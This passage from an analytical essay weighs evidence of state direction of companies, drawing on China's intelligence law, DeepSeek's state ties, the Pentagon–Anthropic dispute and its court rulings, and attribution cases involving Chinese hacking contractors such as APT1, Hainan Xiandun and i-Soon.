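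The narrower reading gives more weight to the words "according to law". On this view, Article 7 gives agencies no power to demand anything, because they must act within powers granted by some other rule. Article 14 contains a similar phrase, allowing agencies to demand help "when legally carrying forth intelligence work", and Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Jeremy Daum, a China-law specialist at Yale, has stressed these limits in response to the common claim that the law turns every citizen into a spy. The drafting history also offers some support. According to Tanner, the May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, and the final law does not. However, a company is still an "organisation" in the ordinary sense, and officials can approach its staff as citizens.

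Huawei relied on the narrow reading. Its Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun, concluded that no law empowers the authorities to make a company plant backdoors in its networks. The Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* reports that the London firm Clifford Chance found the analysis sound but said it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Other lawyers objected that nobody had tested the statute on this point. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questions Zhong Lun's independence because its founding partner was also deputy secretary of the firm's Party organisation.

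Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, raised the more basic objection that, whatever the text permits, a company that received an improper demand would have no independent court to protect it. Daum, starting from the opposing position, similarly argues that the wording matters little because the state's real power over companies does not depend on it. The narrow reading is probably closer to the text, though a manager would probably expect the consequences of refusing to match the broad one.

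Both readings concern what the state could require of a company. The law covers every Chinese organisation, including DeepSeek, so it cannot help an analyst distinguish a company that received an order from one that did not. It does make a denial weaker evidence. Organisations must keep secret any intelligence work they know of, so a company that had received a demand could not lawfully admit it. Huawei has said that no government has ever asked it to do intelligence work, but one would expect it to say this whether or not it had been asked.

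### Influence without ownership

Research on "party-state capitalism" explains why the shareholder register is a poor guide to the state's influence. The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai use this term for a Chinese economy in which the Party's political survival and security have come to matter alongside growth. They point to Party organisations inside companies, small state investments across the private sector, and pressure on companies to conform politically. In 2015 the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng had already argued that large private companies in China resemble state-owned ones because both depend on official favour for market access and subsidies, and both carry out government policy.

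This is a good reason to reject the argument that a privately owned company must be independent, but it does not prove that private companies do what Beijing tells them. Milhaupt and Zheng also describe companies that seek out officials and use those connections for their own profit. If influence without ownership is normal in China, finding it at one AI company reveals little about that company in particular.

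### Orders that companies received

Evidence of state direction is better in other areas of the AI business. In March 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported, citing three people, that DeepSeek's executives had forbidden some researchers to travel abroad freely. Two other people said the government of Zhejiang, where DeepSeek's parent company has its headquarters, was screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. The screening was plainly a state measure, but The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the travel limits.

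The answer became clearer, at least for the later restrictions, in May 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies now required leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before going abroad. The sources were again anonymous, and Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) points out that China has long held the passports of academics and executives at state-owned companies, so the extension to private companies was new. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, employees hand their passports to their employer, and the rule sometimes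 appears as company policy and sometimes as official guidance. An analyst who saw only the company's internal memo could easily mistake a state order for a management decision.

The Next Web also reports that in late April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and several other bodies told AI companies including Moonshot and StepFun to reject American investment unless they had clearance. Unlike most claims about Beijing's role, this one specifies the companies, the act, the state body and the instruction.

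Officials' guidance on chips also became public through a similar leak. In August 2025 journalists reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's after the success of R1. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's. In early September, Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted Nvidia's chips although officials had discouraged the purchases. Later that month the internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop testing and ordering one Nvidia chip. The firmer instruction suggests that companies had not followed the earlier guidance.

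Sometimes the state publishes its instructions. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites and apps. Public documents like this remove the need to rely on unnamed sources, but a draft shows only what the ministry wants, not what companies are already required to do. This one also concerns technology leaving China, while extraction brings technology in.

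Chinese companies do not always do what officials want. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York although the internet regulator had suggested a delay. Within days the regulator opened an investigation and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion, but Beijing blocked the deal. These cases show that defiance can be very expensive, but they also weaken the assumption that whatever a Chinese company does must have been approved in advance.

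In nearly all of these cases the state wanted something that the company or its staff had reason to avoid, so an order is the natural explanation when they comply. Such an order also leaves aggrieved employees and investors who may talk to a reporter. An order to extract a model would leave fewer of them, because extraction saves the company money. The absence of a leak is therefore weaker evidence that no order was given than it would be for a travel ban.

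### DeepSeek's ties, one by one

DeepSeek is the best company to try this method on, because a congressional committee has published a report on it. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security and described its connections to the state. The committee drew on Chinese corporate filings and on work by journalists, security researchers and think tanks. The table sorts the committee's main findings and what reporters have since added.

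| Tie | What the record shows | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership in April 2025 | Liang controlled the company through a partnership that held 99 percent | No state control through shares |
| Ownership in November 2026 | China Mobile indirectly holds about 1.3 percent, and China Telecom has also invested | Benefit, with little capacity |
| Hangzhou technology corridor | DeepSeek operates in a zone that the state subsidises | Benefit, of unknown size |
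| Zhejiang Lab | Unspecified ties to a laboratory that the state considers strategic | Unclear |
| Liang's university teacher | The teacher's research had military uses | None of the three |
| China Mobile code in the login page | User data could reach a state-owned company | Capacity to obtain data |
| Security and data laws | Authorities can demand data held in China | Capacity to obtain data |
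| Censorship | The chatbot altered or withheld answers on 85 percent of sensitive topics in one test | Direction, over content |
| Investor screening | Provincial officials vetted investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders | Direction, over access to investors |
| Travel limits | Executives imposed them in 2025, and officials' approval was reportedly necessary by 2026 | Direction by 2026, over staff |

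Several entries are weaker than the committee made them sound. It emphasized the corridor's official commitment to "Xi Jinping Thought", but Chinese government plans routinely contain such language. It gave no figure for any subsidy to DeepSeek, and the $420 million it reported as DeepSeek's initial funding came from High-Flyer, Liang's own trading firm. The committee also acknowledged that nobody had confirmed how much data the China Mobile code transmitted. China Mobile is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but a company does not acquire that status by using China Mobile's network.

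Secondhand accounts can also overstate a company's ties. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* described the corridor as a state-sponsored development agency and Zhejiang Lab as a hardware company. The committee had called the corridor a government initiative in which DeepSeek operates, and listed the laboratory separately from the hardware distributors. An analyst should trace each tie to the filing or notice that first recorded it.

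The committee's clearest evidence of state direction concerns censorship. Published rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot complies. From this and the company's legal exposure, the committee concluded that DeepSeek's outputs "must be assumed to serve Beijing's strategic interests". A cautious government buyer might reasonably adopt that assumption, but it does not establish that any official chose how DeepSeek trained its models.

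The committee thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. It reported that DeepSeek personnel had worked under aliases, bought dozens of accounts and paid for them through a network of international banking channels. All of this concerns the company's staff. The committee did not identify an official who asked for the work or a state body that paid for the accounts, and none of the ties it reported connects a government office to the people who chose the training data.

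## Applying the same examination to the United States

By the measures used on DeepSeek, Anthropic appeared very close to the US government at the start of 2026. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic still refused in February 2026 when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. An investigator who had taken those ties as evidence of direction would have wrongly concluded that the company did what the Pentagon told it.

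Much of this is public because Anthropic sued. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes emails between the two sides, a Pentagon memo and sworn statements. American judges have also spent sixty years working out when official pressure makes a company's act count as the government's.

### Persuasion and coercion in American law

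The constitutional guarantee of free speech restrains governments, not private companies. An official may criticise a company or ask it for something, but may not use threats to make it silence someone else. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission on youth morality sent a book distributor at least 35 notices listing publications it found objectionable. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but it reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer usually visited after a notice to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor withdrew the books, and the Supreme Court treated this as censorship by the state because few people would feel free to ignore such a notice.

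NRA v. Vullo (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association said Vullo had offered insurers leniency on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. Lower courts had used four factors to tell a threat from persuasion, and the justices found them a useful guide:

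- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the company
- whether the company took the words as a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

In Blum v. Yaretsky (1982), the Supreme Court considered whether New York was responsible when nursing homes moved patients to lower levels of care. The state regulated the homes closely, subsidised them and paid the medical expenses of more than 90 percent of their patients. The Court nevertheless held that the transfers were private acts, because doctors and administrators had made each decision by their own professional standards. A state is responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power, or encouraged the decision so strongly that the law must treat the choice as the state's. Approval or acquiescence is not enough. American law would therefore treat state-tolerated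 acts, and most state-encouraged ones, as private, much as the international control tests do.

In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court also strictly required plaintiffs to show a causal link. Two states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The record ran to more than 26,000 pages and included angry messages from White House officials, but six justices found that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they could not connect the removal of their own posts to particular official messages. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before many of the officials' complaints. The majority did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that one plaintiff had shown the link and that the platforms gave in because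 they depended on the government's goodwill.

An analyst of model extraction faces the same difficulty as those plaintiffs, because the Chinese companies also had reasons of their own.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in such surveillance.

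At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from other agencies and the Pentagon's partners. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. By Vullo's factors this was plainly a threat, since an official with power over the company set a deadline and specified the penalties. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the penalties contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

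Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic was still to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

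| Act | What the record shows | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's work under the $200 million agreement | The Pentagon commissioned it | State-directed |
| Anthropic's agreement to drop most restrictions | The Pentagon asked, before any known threat | State-directed |
| Anthropic's refusal to drop the last two | The Pentagon demanded the opposite | None |
| Federal agencies' removal of Claude | Trump ordered it, and several agencies acted the same day | State-conducted |
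| Defence contractors' moves to drop Claude | Hegseth's order covered them | State-directed |
| One partner's switch to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract | Trump's order covered the agency, but no instruction to the partner is public | State-encouraged, or directed if the agency asked |
| Anthropic's offer of its Mythos model to agencies from April | Anthropic briefed officials, who then discussed working together | State-encouraged at most |

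The state directed several of these acts without any known coercion, including the work Anthropic was glad to do under the $200 million agreement. An analyst who looks only for threats would miss such direction in China too.

The record also shows why a claim should name the specific state body. According to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos in April while the Pentagon was defending the label in court. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that the administration was still not fully aligned on Anthropic in September.

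### Why two courts disagree about the motive

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, though the Pentagon's technology chief considered the ban still in force (Breaking Defense, *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*, 2026). Lin struck the measures down on 27 August as retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Lin's ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring contractors from all dealings with Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the label under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government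 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

Both courts had to decide what caused the punishment. In Lin's court, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech. Lin relied on a four-page Pentagon memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The restrictions had been in place for two years before the Pentagon identified any such risk. In a sworn statement of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but in a second statement a week later he discussed only the risk from future versions. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally imposed the label, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

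The appeals court's majority looked at the same months and found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage, in which the judges note that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and that the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term, so the judges concluded that the refusal was the cause.

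The timing in late February cannot settle this, because Amodei's statement of the 26th was both the final refusal and a public criticism. The January essay is more useful evidence, and it supports the majority, because it contained criticism but no final refusal, and no punishment followed. The memo supports Lin, because in it an official cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason. To assess state direction, an analyst needs to know only that the Pentagon demanded a specific act from a private company and punished it for refusing, which is true on either account.

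The statutes also differ. The law in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, while the 2018 law before the appeals court covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that the motive is irrelevant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but the judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon similarly, arguing that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin's ruling allows, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

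Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. If Henderson is right, it is harder to tell whether another AI company that later agrees to "all lawful uses" wants the business or fears the punishment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

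### Shares in Intel and a cut of Nvidia's sales

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, using $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. Two weeks earlier Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Intel issued the shares because the government asked for them, so the transaction was state-directed. The stake is more than seven times China Mobile's indirect holding in DeepSeek, but it gives the government little formal control over Intel's later decisions, because the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

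The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. By the counterfactual test, the state directed the payment, which Nvidia would hardly have volunteered, but not the sales, which Nvidia had lobbied for and would have made anyway. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not yet put the arrangement into a regulation, so for a time it was about as informal as the guidance Chinese officials give on chip purchases.

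### How visible the pressure is in each country

Intel and Nvidia are listed companies and had to tell their shareholders about these deals. Anthropic's lawsuit forced the government to produce its memo and its agencies' internal messages. Trump and Hegseth announced their orders on social media, and reporters covered the negotiations as they happened. Most of what outsiders know about Beijing's instructions to AI companies comes from anonymous sources. No court has made a Chinese ministry hand over its emails with DeepSeek, and no Chinese AI executive has published a refusal like Amodei's.

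The lack of a known order is therefore good evidence against an American order but only weak evidence against a Chinese one. If the Commerce Department told OpenAI to extract a Chinese model, a contract, a leak or a lawsuit would quite likely reveal it within a few years. A similar instruction to Moonshot could easily stay hidden. But silence is never evidence for an order, and an analyst who treats it as a sign of concealment could use the same reasoning to support any accusation against any company.

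Americans don't see all of their government's pressure on companies either. The Anthropic record is public largely because the company refused the Pentagon's terms and sued. If it had accepted on 27 February, outsiders might have seen a new contract term and never learned the details of the meeting with Hegseth. He said at the meeting that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Much less is known about how those suppliers came to accept the Pentagon's terms. American pressure can also stay hidden for years when the law requires secrecy. In 2008 the government threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day for resisting a demand for users' data. Yahoo lost in a secret court, and the public didn't learn of the threat until 2014.

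### What refusal and court review change

Defenders of the American system can reply that this comparison understates the main difference, which is that American companies can challenge the government in independent courts. Anthropic publicly refused the defence secretary, stayed in business and won in one of two courts, and even Yahoo got a hearing. A Chinese company that defied a ministry could not expect an independent judge to protect it, and Didi's fine shows how heavily it could be punished.

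The reply is largely right, though refusing the government can be expensive in America too. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence-related clients and several billion dollars in 2026, and few companies could risk that. When a company complies even though it could have refused and sued, its compliance is some evidence of what it wants. Compliance is much weaker evidence when the company could not refuse, so a Chinese company's cooperation does not prove that it agreed freely. This difference also makes a Chinese company more likely to obey an order to extract a model, but it does not make it more likely that an official gave such an order.

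## How state orders to hacking contractors have been proved

Hacking cases are the closest precedents for judging whether an AI company acted on a Chinese official's orders. Private companies in China have long broken into foreign networks for police and intelligence agencies, and investigators have had to work out which break-ins an agency requested. In some cases they found payrolls and price lists, but in others they found little more than customers' names. American prosecutors charged people in three of the best-known cases, APT1, Hainan Xiandun and i-Soon, but their evidence has not been tested at trial because the defendants stayed out of American custody.

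### Tracing hackers to a military unit

In 2010 the American security company Mandiant saw no way to tell how far the Chinese government was involved in the hacking it investigated. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) then identified one group of hackers as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The group had stolen data from at least 141 organisations since 2006, most of them in English-speaking countries.

Much of the evidence concerned location. Hackers usually reach their victims through other people's hijacked computers, and Mandiant observed the group logging in to such computers 1,905 times in two years. The keyboard was set to simplified Chinese in 97 percent of those sessions. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, 790 of them in Shanghai. Two of the group's four main blocks of addresses served Pudong, the district where the unit has its headquarters. The hackers usually started at 8 a.m. Beijing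 time and kept to a standard working day, though some sessions ran until midnight. In May 2014 FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, published detailed login figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China* reports that 97.5 percent of the group logged in on weekdays. Three-quarters of the connections fell between 8 a.m. and noon or between 2 and 6 p.m. local time.

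All of this evidence would also fit other Shanghai employers whose staff took a long lunch break. Pudong had about five million residents, so Mandiant overstated its case when it wrote that the only alternative was a secret organisation working "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". Its comparison of the group with the unit was more useful. The group needed at least dozens of operators and stole mainly from organisations that work in English. The unit recruited English speakers and had room for about 2,000 people in one building. An internal China Telecom memo described special fibre-optic connections for the unit, justified on national defence grounds. Mandiant also traced a hacker known as UglyGorilla to the name Wang Dong. The Justice Department (2014) charged five officers of Unit 61398 the following year, and one was named Wang Dong.

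If the hackers were army officers doing army work, the state conducted the hacking, and investigators don't need to find an order. Mandiant still inferred one, reasoning that senior Communist Party members must direct any hacking campaign on this scale because the Chinese army answers to the Party's Central Military Commission. That is a fair inference about who was responsible for the unit, but weaker evidence that any particular leader knew what the unit was stealing.

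The 2014 charges added evidence about who benefited. About three weeks after the American company Alcoa announced a partnership with a Chinese state-owned company, an officer sent Alcoa a phishing email. Thieves later took thousands of messages, some of them about the deal. The unit had also assigned an officer to build a "secret" database of steel industry intelligence for another state-owned company. The database is evidence that the unit had a channel to the company, but not that any particular stolen file passed through it. China accused the United States of fabricating the evidence, according to Security Affairs' *FireEye-Mandiant data confirms DOJ's Findings on APT1*.

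### Intelligence officers who ran a company

Hainan Xiandun was only nominally a private technology company. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2021), the Hainan arm of the Ministry of State Security created it in 2011 to recruit hackers and translators, and gave a university library as its address. State security officers managed its payroll, hacking training and paid holidays, and staff could receive ministry performance awards. One officer, Zhu Yunmin, helped hire Wu Shurong, the hacker charged alongside the officers. In February 2014 another officer, Ding Xiaoyang, checked from the security department's headquarters that the staff's pay and benefits had been sent.

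The indictment links the officers to the hacking through things they did themselves, since running a company doesn't prove that they ordered a particular break-in. In June 2011, the month the ministry's Hainan arm set up the company, Ding registered three web addresses on three consecutive days for malicious software to contact for instructions. Software that the hackers later planted at a California university reported to the second address. In May 2012 Ding and a colleague received hacking software from the ministry for use against foreign victims.

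Some of the targets are also evidence of state direction. By January 2018 the hackers had stolen a Cambodian ministry's data on its talks with China about the Mekong River, which an ordinary technology company would have no use for. In December 2017 they had taken data from a Malaysian rail company while a Chinese state-owned group was seeking a multibillion-dollar contract from it. Other targets are weaker evidence, since private drug companies might also have wanted the Ebola research the hackers were after.

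Outsiders could see much less of this. Google Cloud's profile of the same hackers, whom it calls APT40, reports activity during Chinese working hours and an internet address in Hainan that someone had used to control one of their servers. This places the hackers in Hainan but does not show who employed them. In January 2020 an anonymous research group called Intrusion Truth linked a cluster of Hainan companies to the hacking, partly through their job advertisements and shared contact details. Prosecutors can find out more because they can demand records from American email and cloud companies and may have help from intelligence agencies.

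### Hacking first and finding a buyer later

The security company i-Soon was a real business, with a sales director and competitors. In February 2024 somebody published 190 megabytes of its internal files on GitHub, a website for sharing software. Analysts at Natto, a group that studies Asia, counted 120 agreements in the files. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community*, 66 were with police bodies, 22 with state security bodies, one with the army and 31 with other agencies, state-owned companies, institutes and universities. The army contract was the only one marked secret.

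The files also contained prices. The Star Tribune reports that one local authority in the southwest paid under $15,000 for access to a restricted site of Vietnam's traffic police, and that software for running disinformation campaigns and hacking accounts on X cost $100,000. When the Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers in March 2025, it said the company's price for a hacked email inbox was roughly $10,000 to $75,000.

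Prosecutors say that i-Soon carried out some break-ins at the request of police or state security, and that in other cases it chose the victims itself and then tried to sell what it had stolen to the agencies. It could approach at least 43 police and state security bureaus. KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) cites the researcher Dakota Cary, who describes a competitive market of contractors driven by the government's targeting requirements.

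In this market, a state can buy stolen data without having directed the theft. Suppose i-Soon breaks into a foreign ministry because it expects a provincial security bureau to buy the emails. If no official asked for the break-in, the state did not direct it, even if the bureau buys the emails the next day. Regular purchases encourage i-Soon to do the same again. But if the bureau also asks for next month's emails, it has directed the next theft.

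The counterfactual test is less reliable for companies whose main customer is the government than for companies with ordinary customers. Without the state as a customer, i-Soon would probably not have hacked the foreign ministry, because few others would pay for the ministry's emails. The test therefore suggests that the state directed the hack, even though nobody gave an order.

Hackers sold some of the stolen data elsewhere because no agency wanted it. Prosecutors separately charged Yin Kecheng, a hacker, and Zhou Shuai, who sold some of Yin's stolen data through i-Soon. Only some of the pair's customers had connections to the Chinese government or military. The Washington Times (2021) reported that US Secretary of State Antony Blinken had accused the Ministry of State Security of fostering contract hackers who work for the state and also commit crimes for their own profit. An agency's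 contract with i-Soon is therefore good evidence that the agency ordered the job described, but much weaker evidence that the state ordered the company's other break-ins.

An analyst must also identify which part of the state gave the order. Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official, found no ministry-level clients in the leak, only provincial and lower bodies. The company's website had listed the Ministry of Public Security first among its clients, but a company may describe a city police bureau as the ministry to impress customers. Under international law, a city police bureau's instructions count as China's, but they are not evidence that national leaders approved them.

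### Companies with state customers but no known orders

Public evidence on Salt Typhoon, the hacking campaign against telecommunications networks, shows only that three companies made sales to army and state security units. The Washington Times (2025) names them as Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, and calls them "contract agents". It is also unclear which hacking they supported. The NSA says the activity in the 2025 advisory "partially overlaps" with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, so a security company's finding about Salt Typhoon may not apply to all three companies.

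The August 2026 FBI, NSA and CNMF advisory on QTFY, the hacking group traced to a company in Nanjing, reports that a state security unit called Unit 0718 had a business relationship with Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. This connects a company to a state body but still does not identify an act that the unit ordered.

QTFY's company also did business with Unit 0718 and with a second state security unit, Unit 9086 in Guangxi. Unit 9086 had signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. The same agencies evidently buy from several suppliers. QTFY sold them tools as well as skills. One tool, QScan, searches the internet for vulnerable computers and can attack them. It processed more than two million tasks on one day in 2024. Another, QTRouter, hides where an attack comes from.

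The targets listed in the advisory seem to include both organisations of interest to a state and others that were simply vulnerable. Among them are the US Senate and an election system, but also a children's hospital and a large retailer. In May 2024 the group took data from more than 300 organisations in the United States and elsewhere. Besides doing freelance work, it is active in marketplaces for contracting and subcontracting malicious work, according to NSA (2026). Because QTFY has so many possible customers, an analyst who knows only that it broke into a network cannot tell whether an agency wanted it done.

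An FBI affidavit gives more reason to suspect the state's involvement. According to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026), the affidavit alleges that QTFY's customers were the Ministry of State Security and the army, and that those customers' targets included federal agencies and the Senate. Government personnel also seem to have used QTRouter. If an official used it to attack the Senate, the state conducted that attack with a private company's tool and would not have had to order QTFY to attack anything.

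### Ranking the evidence of an order

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how well each shows that the state asked for a particular act. It omits location, language and working hours because they help to identify the hackers but not whoever instructed them.

| Rank | Evidence | Example | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A document or message assigning the act | A contract that names the network to enter | Insiders who leak it, and intelligence agencies |
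| 2 | Officers in command of the operators | Hainan Xiandun | Intelligence agencies and prosecutors, and sometimes researchers using public records |
| 3 | Payment for the specific act | i-Soon's price for an email inbox | Insiders, banks, and investigators with access to financial records |
| 4 | Delivery of the stolen material to the state | i-Soon's sales to police and state security | Insiders and intelligence agencies, and occasionally the victim |
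| 5 | Targets with no commercial value to the company | Cambodia's Mekong talks | Victims and the security companies they hire |

An assignment comes first because it records the request itself. It should predate the act and be specific enough to identify it. A contract for "network security services" could refer to a break-in or a training course, and i-Soon also trained police officers to hack.

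Evidence that officers were in command ranks almost as high, particularly if they helped with the operation, as Ding did by registering the web addresses. It would rank lower if they had only sat on the company's board. Evidence of a payment can be as strong as a contract if the payment was made before the break-in and specifically for it. A payment made afterwards may show only that an agency bought what a contractor had already stolen.

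Delivery has the same weakness and is also hard to observe. A victim may recognise its own design in a competitor's product, but outsiders may never notice secret emails in a police database. The choice of target comes last. It is the easiest evidence to obtain, and a target such as the Mekong talks makes state involvement much more likely. But a contractor can also choose such a target on its own, expecting the state to buy the results.

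Different kinds of evidence are more convincing together, provided they concern the same act. An order to hack one ministry, a payment for hacking a second and a delivery of files stolen from a third would not prove that the state ordered all three thefts.

### False flags, forged leaks and genuine leaks

Hackers sometimes plant clues to incriminate someone else, a tactic known as a false flag. In February 2018 an attack disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The malicious software contained traces that pointed to a North Korean hacking group, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had forged one of the most important traces. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

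Mandiant considered whether somebody had planted the evidence pointing to Shanghai. The impostors would have had to keep up the pretence for years, without a mistake, in places where they could not expect a victim to look. By the same reasoning, an investigator in another case can give more weight to traces that the hackers had no reason to think anyone would see. For example, several years of payroll correspondence that agrees with bank records would be much harder to fake than a Chinese phrase in malicious software.

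A forged document is more dangerous than a forged technical trace, because a single page can serve as false proof that the state gave the order. Forgers can also hide it among genuine files. In 2017, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab compared documents stolen from the journalist David Satter with the versions published by a pro-Russian group. They found that somebody had altered the published versions to make independent reporting in Russia look like a foreign plot.

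i-Soon's files went through several checks before outsiders relied on them:

- **Origin.** Nobody publicly established who took the files or why. Paganini (2024), in *Hacking firm I-Soon data leak revealed Chinese gov hacking capabilities*, reports that researchers traced an email address connected with the leak to a registration on 15 January, a month before the files appeared. That suggests planning, but it would fit a disgruntled employee or a foreign agency.
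- **Agreement with known facts.** SentinelLabs' *Unmasking I-Soon* (2024) found that the contents matched public research on Chinese hackers, but still called their authenticity undecided. This caution was sensible, since a forger could have read the same research.
- **Confirmation from inside.** Two employees told the Associated Press that i-Soon and the police were investigating the leak, as The Record's *Leaked documents open the lid on China's commercial hacking industry* reports. People do not usually investigate a leak that never happened, but the employees did not vouch for every file.
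- **Independent records.** Before the leak, i-Soon's website had listed 11 provincial-level security bureaus and about 40 city police departments among its clients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). This supports the contracts, and it also makes the Chinese government's reported statement that it had "no links" to the activities, quoted by HarfangLab, hard to accept as a denial of any connection with i-Soon.

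Victims can check a leak too. The BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, found log files from hacked Asian telecommunications companies among the leaked documents, and those companies could compare the files with their own records. The American charges of 2025 also support the general picture, but prosecutors may have used the leak to prepare them, so an analyst should not automatically count them as a separate source.

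An authentic document can still contain false statements. i-Soon's sales material was meant to win customers, so its staff had reason to exaggerate what they could hack and whom they worked for. A signed contract or an invoice is better evidence than a presentation. Leakers may also leave out files that would change the conclusion, such as a refusal from the agency or a cancelled order.

### The same evidence in an extraction case

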